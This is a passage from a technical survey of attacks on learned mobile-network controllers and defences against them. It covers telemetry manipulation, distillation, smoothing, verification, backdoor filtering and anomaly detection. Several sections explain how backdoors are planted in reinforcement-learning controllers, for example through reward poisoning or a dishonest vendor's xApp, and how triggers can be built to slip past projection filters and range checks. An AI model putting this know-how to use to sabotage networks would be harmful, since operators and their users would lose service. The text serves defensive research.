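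Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, saves time by reusing runs recorded without an attack. It calculates how much more or less likely an attacker could make each recorded action, then reweights the runs to estimate the return under attack. Part of its speed comes from the team's choice of batch size, although the table uses the version whose batch size is closest to those of the other methods. On a third robot, Walker2d, Advis did best against the strongest attackers, but the older penalty did better on average once the comparison covered more than the worst 2%.

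The Walker2d results also show how much a robustness figure depends on the attackers. Zhang and colleagues reported a reward of 2,468 for their penalty under the strongest of five attacks. In Andam and colleagues' version of the test, which used newer simulation software and far more attackers, the penalty's lowest reward was 401. Neither paper has comparable results for any of these methods on a network controller, so the methods may rank differently there than in the table.

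### Distillation in an O-RAN test

Several O-RAN experiments use an xApp that detects radio interference. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an xApp that looks for a jammer in the signals from phones to the base station. If the xApp detects a jammer, the network switches to adaptive coding, which sends data more slowly but more reliably when the signal is poor. Otherwise, the network uses the fastest coding available. An attacker who hides the jammer from the xApp therefore makes the network send data too fast for the conditions, and many blocks arrive with errors.

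Chiejina and colleagues tested two versions, one using spectrograms (images of signal strength by frequency over time) and the other using four performance measurements, including throughput and error rate. A malicious xApp with full knowledge of the models changed this data in the shared database. Changes of up to 0.1 per value reduced the spectrogram version's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the measurement version's from 97.9% to 3.7%.

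Their preferred defence was defensive distillation. Developers train one model, the teacher, and then train a second model of the same design, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as the right answers. The teacher's probabilities come from the softmax function with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for answer $i$. If the scores are 4 for "interference" and 0 for "no interference", the probability of interference is about 98% at $T=1$ and 60% at $T=10$. The softer figures contain more information about how close a case was. The student's training loss combines the two goals:

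$$L = \alpha L_{\text{answers}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Chiejina and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, so matching the teacher counted for 90% of the loss. The xApp then ran only the student, which was the same size as the original model, so the defence did not increase decision time.

Distillation restored accuracy under attack to 96% for the spectrogram version and 98.3% for the measurement version. Throughput on the laboratory network also returned to about normal. Adversarial training helped the measurement version somewhat and the spectrogram version very little, so the study concluded that distillation was better.

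However, the comparison put adversarial training at a disadvantage. The developers trained with changes of only 0.02, then tested with changes up to five times as large. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on small changes to resist much larger ones.

The distillation result has a different weakness. Both attacks in the study use the model's gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input. Distillation can make that gradient very small or uninformative without moving the boundary between "interference" and "no interference" by much. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though small input changes can still make the model misclassify. Chiejina and colleagues do not report recomputing the attack for the distilled model, and they left stronger attacks for later work. The 98.3% therefore applies only to the attacks they ran, and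 an attacker who adapts to the distilled model could do better.

### An attack without access to the model

Gajjar and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, tested the same defences in 2025 against a black-box attacker who trained an imitation model on the original model's inputs and decisions. This attack bypasses distillation's main protection because the attacker uses the imitation's gradient instead of the original model's.

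For the xApp, Gajjar and colleagues built an over-the-air testbed with a base station, a phone-like device, a jammer and a near-real-time RIC. They collected 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference. The models imitating the xApp ranged from a single-layer model to large image-recognition networks. The best, DenseNet121, matched the xApp's decisions 99.6% of the time.

Computing a new change for every spectrogram was too slow, so Gajjar and colleagues also used a universal perturbation, a single change computed in advance that works on most inputs. They measured its strength by average perturbation distance. Their formula adds up the differences over a whole image, but the values they reported are close to the change in each pixel. For a limit of 0.05 per pixel, they reported a distance of 0.05, whereas the formula would give about 11 for an image of that size.

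Without a defence, the DenseNet-based universal change cut the xApp's accuracy to 74.5% at a distance of 0.096 and to 37.3% at 0.159. For the live network test, the attacker switched to MobileNetV2, a lighter imitation model. In that test, the xApp often missed the jammer, throughput fell, and more blocks arrived with errors.

Gajjar and colleagues then hardened the xApp with distillation and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they made altered copies of 1,500 clean spectrograms at seven strengths from 0.02 to 0.5 and trained on the originals and copies, 12,000 images in total. The attack still succeeded against both defences, but it needed about 0.05 more average perturbation to overcome distillation and about 0.16 more to overcome adversarial training. Gajjar and colleagues call a distance of 0.35 a hard boundary for the defence.

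The study counts an attack as successful when it cuts accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The undefended xApp fell to 50% at a change size somewhere between 0.096 and 0.159. If the defence test used the same universal change, distillation forced the attacker to increase it by roughly a third to a half, while adversarial training forced the attacker to at least double it. A larger change is easier for a monitor to notice, so adversarial training still has value even though it did not stop the attack.

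The second target was the power-saving rApp, which the attacker tried to make issue a specific command, such as switching off both capacity cells in a sector. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker using the best imitation of the model succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 78.6% for an attacker who had the real model. Adversarial training again protected better overall, but distillation did better against small changes. The increases of 0.05 and 0.16 apply only to the xApp.

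If the rApp's loads run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would let an attacker report a 60% load as 10%, and a simple comparison with neighbouring cells should have a good chance of catching that. Smaller changes are harder to catch but less useful to the attacker. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the four imitations produced the attacker's chosen command in 1% to 15% of attempts, although they caused some wrong command in 16% to 25%.

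The later study gives stronger evidence about distillation because its attacker did not rely on the protected model's gradient. The study probably overstates how well adversarial training protects the rApp, because the developers made their training examples with DenseNet121, the same imitation model the attacker used, and an operator would not know which imitation an attacker had chosen.

### Randomised smoothing

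Unlike adversarial training and distillation, randomised smoothing rules out a successful attack if the change to the input is small enough. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and takes the most common answer. A small malicious change cannot shift this vote very far, because adding noise to the original and altered inputs produces largely overlapping ranges of copies.

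With bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input value, and a winning answer that has probability $p$ of at least one half, the answer cannot change as long as the total size of the attacker's change stays below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $p=0.9$ gives 1.28. Size is measured as straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. Since the operator estimates $p$ from a limited number of runs, the guarantee comes with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee covers the stability of one decision, which may still be wrong.

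This way of measuring size makes large inputs hard to protect. Chiejina and colleagues' spectrograms have 16,384 pixels, so a change of 0.1 to every pixel has a total size of 12.8. Their measurement version takes only 60 values, so the same change to each totals about 0.77. To cover a change of 0.77 with $p = 0.98$, $\sigma$ would have to be nearly 0.38. If the measurements run from 0 to 1, noise that strong could hide the difference between a jammed and an ordinary signal.

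Gajjar and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests because it adds time to each decision. In Chiejina and colleagues' timings, the spectrogram loop took 546 milliseconds in total, including 44 to run the model, so about 11 runs would fit within the one-second limit. Even if all 11 gave the same answer, the guarantee at 99.9% confidence would cover a change of less than a tenth of $\sigma$. The measurement model took 2.35 milliseconds per run, so about 400 runs would fit, giving a guarantee of up to $2.1\sigma$. Running copies of either model in parallel would allow more runs. The power-saving rApp, with 15 minutes between decisions, has time for thousands of runs.

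### Verifying a congestion controller

Formal verification either proves that a model meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range or finds an input for which it fails. Learned congestion controllers are good candidates because their input is a short list of numbers and their requirements are easy to write down. For instance, a sender should not slow down when delay is low and almost no packets are lost.

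A toy controller shows how a proof works. Suppose it changes its sending rate by

$$u = 0.3 - 2\max(0,\,d-0.1) - 4\ell$$

where $d$ is the extra delay as a fraction of the minimum delay and $\ell$ is the share of packets lost. Let $d$ be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 and $\ell$ anywhere from 0 to 0.02. The "max" term then lies between 0 and 0.05, so $u$ lies between 0.12 and 0.3. The controller speeds up for every combination in the range, and nobody has to test the combinations one by one.

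A real neural network has many such "max" terms, each of which can be zero or active. Chiejina and colleagues' small measurement model has 112, which gives up to $2^{112}$ combinations. Exact verifiers can rule out most combinations early, but their running time may still rise steeply with the size of the model. A quicker method, convex relaxation, replaces each term with a simpler region that contains it and calculates outer limits for the final output. If those limits meet the requirement, the proof is valid; otherwise, the requirement may still hold, but the method cannot show it.

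Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation both to train policies and to count the actions that no permitted change to the observations could alter. One Pong controller, trained using a search for bad observations instead, kept a perfect score under attack, but convex relaxation could not certify any of its actions. The controller may have been safe in practice, but its score under that attack was the only evidence.

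A congestion controller also has to behave well over time. whiRL, a platform for verifying learned controllers, combines neural-network verification with model checking, which explores how a system can behave over several steps. It can search for a sequence in which the network has spare capacity but the sender keeps sending slowly. In case studies on congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling, whiRL proved some requirements and found situations that violated others.

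Canopy uses verification to train congestion controllers. A yes-or-no proof gives little information about how to improve a controller, so Canopy calculates how well the controller meets a requirement across a range of inputs and rewards improvement. It aims to produce a controller that adapts well to ordinary conditions and remains reliable in the worst ones.

If the requirement is that a controller speed up when it reads low delay, a controller that provably meets it will also speed up when an attacker makes the delay on a congested link appear low. To cover that attack, the requirement must relate the controller's action to the true delay and hold for every false reading the attacker could produce.

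### What carries over to software-defined networking

In a software-defined network, a central model might read the load on every link and then choose between two routes. It picks from a fixed list, as in cell switching, so the same penalty on changed actions applies. The permitted set $B(s)$, however, has to describe a different attacker. A compromised switch can misreport the load on all its own links at once, perhaps by a large amount, but it cannot alter the counters on other switches.

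Suppose the model scores route A at 0.62 and route B at 0.55. If the switch can misreport each load by up to 5 percentage points, a verifier might find that A's score stays between 0.58 and 0.66 and B's between 0.49 and 0.57. The model would then choose A whatever the switch reported within that limit. With larger false reports, the ranges could overlap and the proof would fail. The operator could narrow them again by comparing the counters at both ends of each link, because a large false report would not match the count from an uncompromised neighbour.

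A proof for this network would not necessarily hold after the operator adds a link or retrains the model, since either change could alter the scores. The operator would have to run the verifier again, which may take a long time if a single central model sets many routes.

### Choosing a method

The threat model should determine how large a change the controller is hardened against. For the power-saving rApp, a sensible target is the largest false load that would pass the comparison with neighbouring cells. Hardening against larger changes reduces normal performance for little benefit. Gajjar and colleagues got better results from adversarial training with changes of seven strengths than from distillation, so training should include several sizes up to that target.

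Hardening can reduce the rApp's normal performance. If it eliminated the extra energy saving that China Mobile got from AI, fixed thresholds would save as much energy without a learned model to attack. The operator should therefore compare the hardened model with both the unhardened model and the fixed thresholds, at the same limit on outage decisions.

xApps have limited time to make each decision, which restricts the defences they can use. Adversarial training, distillation and the penalty on changed actions add computation only before deployment. So does verification, though it works better on small models. In Chiejina and colleagues' tests, the model that used measurements had 6,546 parameters, compared with 163,922 for the one that used spectrograms, and was about as accurate without an attack. The smaller model would be easier to verify and fast enough for some smoothing, so the choice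 of input data can matter as much as the choice of defence.

Andam and colleagues' hardening methods took between 1.4 and 3.9 times as long as ordinary training, and a controller that needs regular updates would require that extra time at each retraining. An operator that buys a finished model may not be able to retrain it at all. The operator can still use smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs, but a model that has never trained on noisy data may perform poorly when the noise is strong enough to protect it.

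## Checking third-party controllers for backdoors

Hardening mostly protects against small changes to the input, but a backdoor's trigger can be any pattern the attacker chose during training. Operators often cannot retrain a purchased controller, so researchers have developed methods that don't change the model. Some clean the telemetry before it reaches the model, and others use a simulated network to search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour.

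### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

An acceptance test runs the controller on ordinary data and checks that it performs well. Let $\pi^*$ be a good policy, $\pi^\dagger$ a backdoored one, $\Delta$ the trigger and $a_{\text{harm}}$ the action that the attacker wants. The attacker aims for a policy with two properties:

$$\pi^\dagger(s)=\pi^*(s)\ \text{on ordinary data},\qquad \pi^\dagger(s+\Delta)=a_{\text{harm}}$$

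Tests on ordinary data only show how a controller behaves when a backdoor's trigger is absent. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes two agents, one with a backdoor and one without, trained to cross a small grid without stepping in lava. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 runs without the trigger. When the trigger appeared, a cross formed by certain lava squares, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

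Even a year-long trial could easily miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger for the power-saving rApp requires the loads on three cells to fall in narrow bands, each covering 1% of readings. If the loads were independent, that combination would occur about once in a million decisions. The rApp makes 35,040 decisions a year, so the trial would have about a 3% chance of encountering the trigger. The attacker could also choose a combination that never occurs naturally. Even if the trigger did appear, one odd decision would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary mistakes that Reiss and colleagues counted.

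### How backdoors get into a learned policy

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning controller by changing a small share of the rewards. The attacker adds a trigger to some training observations and rewards a harmful action whenever the trigger is present. The other rewards stay the same, so the controller also learns its intended task.

An attacker can backdoor a controller without running its training. Developers sometimes train a controller alongside policies from other suppliers, and *Fox in the Henhouse* shows that one of those policies can poison the training data just by interacting with the environment in permitted ways. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the victim's return by 80%.

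Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes three more ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can tamper with the software component that stores experience during training, edit the model's weights after training, or exploit hardware faults to flip bits in memory while a clean model is running. The last two would leave no evidence in the vendor's training records. Vyas tested these attacks on games and small simulated worlds, not on network controllers.

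### A backdoor in a working xApp

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, planted a backdoor in an xApp, a type of O-RAN controller, and ran it on a working near-real-time RIC. The xApp chooses one of 21 ways to divide a cell's 50 resource blocks among three slices, which are virtual networks that share the same radio equipment. Its training data contained 35.5 million observations from 73 hours of operation on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. The researchers played a dishonest vendor that wanted the mobile-broadband slice to receive only three blocks whenever the backdoor's trigger appeared.

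TrojDRL and SleeperNets are two published attacks that alter the rewards used in training. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets adjusts rewards after a training run ends, based on what happened during the run. In a comparison of the two, TrojDRL's trigger worked less than 1% of the time. SleeperNets' trigger worked about 90% of the time when the attacker poisoned 1% or 10% of the observations, but only about 3% of the time with 0.5% poisoned and about 1% with 25%.

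One explanation Lacava and colleagues offer for the failure at 25% is that the model learned to always give broadband three blocks. That model would perform badly on ordinary data and fail an acceptance test, so the test stops at least crude attacks.

On the live RIC, the researchers introduced the trigger about 21 seconds into the run. The broadband slice's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to 3, with occasional recoveries, and its throughput fell by 87% on average. The experiment had only one phone, connected over an emulated radio channel, so it shows that the attack works with real RIC software but provides little evidence of how much it would affect users of a busy commercial cell.

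The trigger in this run combined a count of connected phones with a reading of a phone's spare transmission power. Both values lay between the minimum and maximum in the dataset, so a simple range check would accept them, but neither value occurs in the dataset. An operator could therefore replay all 35.5 million observations without setting off the backdoor. Comparing live readings with a list of previously observed values would have exposed this trigger.

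Lacava and colleagues also tried a trigger made of impossible negative values, such as a throughput below zero, and it worked just as well. An operator can block that kind of trigger with a simple check that rejects impossible readings before they reach the model.

### Removing triggers by projection

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a filter to remove triggers whose form the defender does not know. It keeps only the kinds of variation found in normal observations. *ORAN-DEFEND* applies this filter to mobile-network telemetry, where measurements tend to move together. When a phone's signal weakens, for example, the base station uses slower coding and the data rate falls. A window of telemetry may therefore contain 160 numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways.

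The method works as follows:

1. Run the xApp in a trusted test cell and collect $n$ windows of clean telemetry. Each window $s$ contains eight measurements at 20 successive steps, rescaled to have the same average and spread.
2. Subtract the average window $\hat\mu$ from each one and place the results side by side in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, in order of how much the clean data vary along them:

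$$[\,s_1-\hat\mu,\ \dots,\ s_n-\hat\mu\,]=U\Sigma V^\top$$

3. Keep the first $d$ columns and call them $U_d$. The main experiments used $d=20$.
4. During operation, replace each live window with its projection onto those directions:

$$\hat s=\hat\mu+U_dU_d^\top(s-\hat\mu)$$

5. Measure the remainder, which is the part that the projection removed, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

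$$\rho(s)=\|s-\hat s\|>\tau$$

The threshold is the level that 1% of the clean windows exceed. The controller acts on $\hat s$ whether or not the alarm goes off, so the filter can stop a trigger that the alarm misses.

Suppose the filter receives two measurements, a cell's load and its number of active users, both rescaled to average zero. Suppose also that they always rise and fall together in normal operation, so clean data lie along the direction (1,1). The projection replaces both numbers with their average, which leaves a clean reading of (0.8, 0.8) unchanged.

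If the attacker adds (1,−1), the reading becomes (1.8, −0.2), and the projection restores it to (0.8, 0.8). If the attacker adds (1,0), the reading becomes (1.8, 0.8), and the projection turns it into (1.3, 1.3). This removes half of the change to the first number but makes the second number wrong too. The table includes a trigger along the clean direction.

| Trigger | What reaches the controller | Length of the remainder | Share of the trigger's length outside the clean direction |
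|---|---|---|---|
| (1,−1) | (0,0) | 1.41 | 100% |
| (1,0) | (0.5,0.5) | 0.71 | 71% |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 0 | 0% |

With the last trigger, the filter removes nothing and the alarm doesn't go off, because the false reading only makes the cell look busier than it is.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the controller can lose under attack when it uses this filter. *ORAN-DEFEND* gives it in this form:

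$$V^*-\hat V\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible expected return without an attack, and $\hat V$ is the return of the filtered controller under attack. $L$ limits how quickly the policy's output changes with its input. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the clean data along one direction, so the square root measures how much normal variation the filter discards. $D$ is 160, the number of values in a window, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ accounts for estimating the directions from a limited sample.

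The proof requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the clean directions, like (1,−1) in the example, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to such triggers. The proof also assumes that the backdoored policy behaves like a good one on clean data and that triggered readings have a bounded average size.

Even when those conditions hold, the limit is too loose to guarantee a level of service, so the case for the filter rests on the experiments. They used $\gamma=0.99$, which makes the first fraction $10{,}000L$. The discarded variation was 0.69 when the filter kept 80 directions, and more when it kept fewer. If 0.69 is the sum under the square root, the first term is about $8{,}300L$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the limit adds no information unless $L$ is below about 0.012.

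### Results on recorded telemetry

*ORAN-DEFEND* used 16,482 windows of recorded Colosseum data and a controller with two actions, one that maintains service and one that degrades it. The researchers planted backdoors with four published attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL (which poisons only the most sensitive training steps) and Q-Incept (which inserts invented records into the experience the model learns from). They estimated the clean directions from 2,048 windows and ran each test for 80 episodes of 50 steps, too few to rule out rare failures.

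The main measure was recovery, the share of the lost return that the filter restored:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{J_{\text{filtered}}-J_{\text{attacked}}}{J_{\text{normal}}-J_{\text{attacked}}}$$

In the main test, recovery was 100% for all four attacks, and the size of the remainder separated triggered windows from clean ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers had built the triggers to satisfy the proof's assumption. They took a harmful change to the telemetry and removed the part that lay along the clean directions, which is the part the filter would have missed.

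When the researchers used the whole change instead, projection failed against three of the four attacks. The table also gives results for an autoencoder they trained on clean windows.

| Attack | Share of the trigger's length outside the clean directions | Recovery with projection | Recovery with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
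| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Another table in the paper lists SleeperNets' recovery with projection as 7.5%, but the filter failed by either figure. The alarm detected these three attacks little better than chance. Triggered windows sometimes left a smaller remainder than clean ones because the false data had less of the irregular variation that the filter removes.

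*ORAN-DEFEND* proposes the share in the second column as a single measure of whether the filter will work. This share explains the results well, but an operator cannot calculate it without knowing the trigger. The paper also describes a small neural network that separated triggered from clean windows perfectly, so the telemetry contains enough information to detect these triggers. However, training such a network requires labelled examples, which an operator would not have for an unknown trigger.

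Vyas and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a trigger resembling normal data could defeat projection. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, their trigger was a missing tile. Missing tiles are common in the game, but its rules made this particular gap practically impossible. Projection removed a white square in the corner of the screen but left the gap in place. In *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues built backdoors with triggers of this kind in four environments to help researchers develop defences.

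The recovery figures are also limited evidence that service recovered for users. The controller received a fixed penalty each time it chose the harmful action. With a penalty of 0.12, the return under attack was −4.91. Without the penalty, it was −0.16. Over 50 discounted steps, a penalty of 0.12 adds up to about 4.7, which is nearly all the loss. A recovery of 100% therefore means the controller went back to choosing the harmless action. The study did not use a live RIC, where researchers could have measured whether users' throughput also recovered.

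### Calibration data and the autoencoder

Projection depends on the clean windows containing no triggered data. When the researchers made triggered data 10% of the calibration sample, recovery from BadRL's full trigger fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the filter treated the trigger as part of normal operation. An operator should therefore collect the sample in a controlled test cell rather than from the live network.

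The required sample size is unclear. The paper reports 100% recovery with only eight samples, but calls them "states" in one place and "episodes" in another. Eight windows can define at most seven directions after subtracting their average, too few for the 20 that the test supposedly used. Eight episodes of 50 steps would supply up to 400 windows, which is far more plausible. Until someone clarifies the figure, the default of 2,048 windows is safer.

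The autoencoder does better than projection because it can learn curved patterns and limits on normal values. In the two-measurement example, projection leaves (10,10) unchanged because it lies along the clean direction, even if no clean reading went above 2. An autoencoder trained only on normal readings will probably move it closer to those readings. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, the autoencoder compressed each window from 160 numbers to 24 and rebuilt it before passing it to the controller.

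The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. A dishonest vendor could train an autoencoder on similar telemetry and look for a trigger that survives the rebuilding. As with distillation, the results may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

Operators can also monitor the model itself. Vyas and colleagues found that the trigger produced unusual activity inside the policy network even when it blended into the environment. They trained simple classifiers on 10,000 episodes without triggers to recognise normal activity. In one of the best results, a classifier detected 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. This method requires access to the policy network's internal values, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

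### Searching for triggers with Plan2Cleanse

*Plan2Cleanse* looks for backdoor triggers before an attacker uses them. It covers triggers that unfold over several steps, such as an unusual sequence of signals from a phone. A filter that examines one observation at a time may miss these. The defender needs a simulator and permission to query the model, but not its weights or training data.

The search treats the attacker as a player whose aim is to minimise the controller's reward. If $b_t$ is what the attacker does at step $t$, the search looks for the sequence that maximises the controller's loss:

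$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(-r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\big)\right]$$

Trying every sequence would take far too long, so *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte-Carlo tree search:

1. Start a simulation in which the defender controls one phone and the other phones behave normally.
2. Choose the next signal for that phone, either at random or close to the most harmful signal found so far.
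3. Run the controller and the simulator forward to see how much reward the controller loses.
4. Use the result to update the scores of the earlier steps, so that the search spends more time extending harmful sequences.
5. Replay the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

While the controller is running, the software compares each phone's behaviour with the triggers found in the search. If it finds a close match, it simulates several alternatives to the controller's chosen action and uses the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, the controller works as usual.

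The researchers tested this in a simulated mobile network where the controller connects phones to base stations and sets transmission power. They compared it with *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which trains a second model to activate the backdoor and then retrains the controller to remove it. Each search ran for up to 1,000 episodes, and the table gives the share of searches that found at least one trigger.

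| How often the trigger activates the backdoor | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Tree search had its largest advantage on the backdoors that were hardest to activate. It reported no triggers in models without backdoors. After finding a trigger, it kept data rates under attack above 11.5 gigabytes per second for the two harder groups of backdoors, compared with 12.1 for a controller without a backdoor.

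About a quarter of searches still missed the hardest backdoors, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor. If searches were independent, three searches would all miss such a backdoor only about 2% of the time. But some backdoors may be much harder to find than others, in which case repeating the same search would help less.

The search also covers only the attacks and harms that the defender includes. A simulation in which a phone sends strange signals cannot reveal a trigger that depends on a falsified database entry. A score based on total throughput might miss a backdoor that slightly favours one company's customers. Any trigger that the search misses will also evade the protection during operation, because the software intervenes only when it detects something found in the search.

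Choosing a replacement action took an average of 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is fast enough for many xApps, but too slow for those that must act every 10 milliseconds. The paper describes the calculation in two different ways, as 50 simulations of one step and as 10 simulations of five steps. Both involve 50 simulated steps, but looking five steps ahead could catch delayed harm that a one-step simulation would miss.

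### Comparing what the methods need

The methods require different things from the vendor and the operator. Projection and the autoencoder need control over the model's inputs, while *Plan2Cleanse* needs a realistic simulator and the ability to override the model's actions.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean data | Computing before use | Computing during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in *ORAN-DEFEND* | Control of its inputs | 2,048 windows by default | One matrix decomposition | About 6,400 multiplications per decision |
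| Autoencoder in *ORAN-DEFEND* | Control of its inputs | Clean windows for training | Training the autoencoder | One run of the autoencoder per decision |
| Activity monitor from Vyas and colleagues | Its internal values | 10,000 episodes | Training a simple classifier | One run of the classifier per decision |
| *PolicyCleanse* | Its weights | None | Training a second model, then retraining the controller | None |
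| *Plan2Cleanse* | Queries, plus control of its actions | None | Up to 1,000 simulated episodes per search | About 26 milliseconds when it suspects a trigger |

Projection takes little compute for O-RAN because the windows are small. Vyas and colleagues found that the original method took several days on Breakout, longer than training the agent, because the game's images contain far more numbers than an O-RAN window.

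*Plan2Cleanse* directly compares projection and planning on Atari games with small visible patches as triggers. Projection did slightly better under attack, scoring 21.5 in Breakout compared with 20.5 for planning. Without an attack, planning left the normal score of 22.9 unchanged, while projection reduced it by about 6%. Projection changes every input, so the operator loses some performance even if the model has no backdoor. Neither study compared the two methods on the same network controller.

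A filter should also be the last step before the model. Lacava and colleagues describe triggers that enter between the base station and the RIC, in the shared database, or after an xApp has read from the database. A filter at the edge of the RIC would catch only the first kind. Filtering just before the model may be impossible if the vendor supplies the model inside a closed application. A dishonest vendor could also put the harmful behaviour in the application's ordinary code, where cleaning the model's inputs might not affect it.

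For the power-saving rApp, an operator could first search for backdoors in a virtual copy of the network. A simulated attacker would falsify cell loads, and each attempt would be scored by the number of users who lose service when a busy cell is put to sleep. Because the rApp's control loop is slow, the operator would also have time to run an autoencoder on the live readings.

A trigger could still consist of normal readings at the wrong time of day. For example, a backdoor might respond when every cell in a district reports its usual 3 a.m. load at 6 p.m. These readings normally occur together at night, so an autoencoder that does not receive the time of day would probably pass them through unchanged. The operator would need to compare the readings with the usual load for that hour, or rely on the separate limit on how many cells may sleep at once.

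## Detecting manipulated telemetry in a live network

Even a controller without a backdoor can make harmful decisions if its telemetry is false, so an operator also needs to check readings as they arrive. Many methods for this come from industrial control, where a computer adjusts valves or heaters according to sensor readings. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes physics-based detection, which compares those readings with the values a mathematical model of the plant predicts. Mobile networks have no equally exact model, because load depends on what people do. But radio capacity, user numbers and conditions in nearby cells still limit what a true reading can be.

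### Range and consistency checks

The simplest detector rejects impossible values. A cell's load cannot be below 0% or above 100%, and its throughput cannot exceed what the resource blocks in use could carry. Other checks compare figures that should agree. For example, a phone that moves between two cells should be counted as a departure from one and an arrival at the other. These checks need no training data and take almost no computing time.

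A range check misses any false value that looks ordinary, including the in-range trigger that Lacava and colleagues planted. A consistency check fails if the attacker can change all the related readings together. Suppose the readings are $y = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the true state of the system, $H$ describes how that state produces the readings, and $e$ is noise. The operator finds the estimate $\hat x$ that best fits the readings, then checks how much error remains. If the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, the best estimate moves by $c$ and the remaining error stays the same:

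$$(y+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)=y-H\hat x$$

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a standard 14-node power-grid model. A check on one set of readings at a time scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from normal data. A compromised cell could try the same by lowering its reported load, throughput and user count in proportion.

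### Comparing neighbouring cells

That cell's telemetry would still have to match its neighbours'. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes the general method, which uses trusted sensors to identify abnormal data from other sensors whose readings are normally correlated with theirs. MARRS, the detector from the *Rogue Cell* study, does this with neural networks, but a simpler version needs only a few weeks of load records.

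Suppose a cell's evening load is usually 90% of its neighbours' average, give or take 6 percentage points. If the neighbours average 70%, the expected load is 63%. A report of 40% is 23 points below that, almost four times the usual deviation. A report of 55% is 8 points below the expected load and would probably pass.

The comparison misses false reports that stay within the usual deviation, and it can fail if the attacker controls several cells. Using the neighbours' median instead of their average helps, because an attacker who controls three of seven neighbours cannot move the median outside the range of the four honest reports. The comparison can also raise false alarms when only one cell's traffic changes, as it might during a concert.

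### Comparing readings with forecasts

An operator can compare each reading with a forecast even when a cell has no similar neighbours. The residual $r_k$ is the difference between the reading and the forecast at step $k$. The forecast must account for the controller's own actions, because load on a coverage cell rises when the controller puts a nearby capacity cell to sleep.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, used a Kalman filter, which forecasts the next readings from a model of the process and then corrects itself with each new set. To combine several residuals into one score, they calculated

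$$z_k=r_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r_k$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the residuals normally vary, separately and together. Without an attack, the average score equals the number of readings in the set. The chi-squared test raises an alarm when a single score exceeds a threshold.

With only one reading, the score is $(r_k/\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the residual. Suppose the errors in forecasts of a cell's load follow a bell curve with a spread of 4 percentage points. A threshold of 6.63 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and corresponds to a residual of about 10.3 points, so an attacker could report a load 10 points too low every 15 minutes without setting off an alarm.

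Lowering the threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. The choice of forecast also matters. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares readings with the path the controller had planned for the system, rather than with an estimate of its current state. A network controller that plans ahead could provide a similar plan to compare readings with.

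### Adding up small residuals

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up residuals over time so that a series of small ones can raise an alarm. Page devised it as a repeated version of the sequential test that Wald published in 1947. Murguia and Ruths give the recursion as

$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+z_k-b)$$

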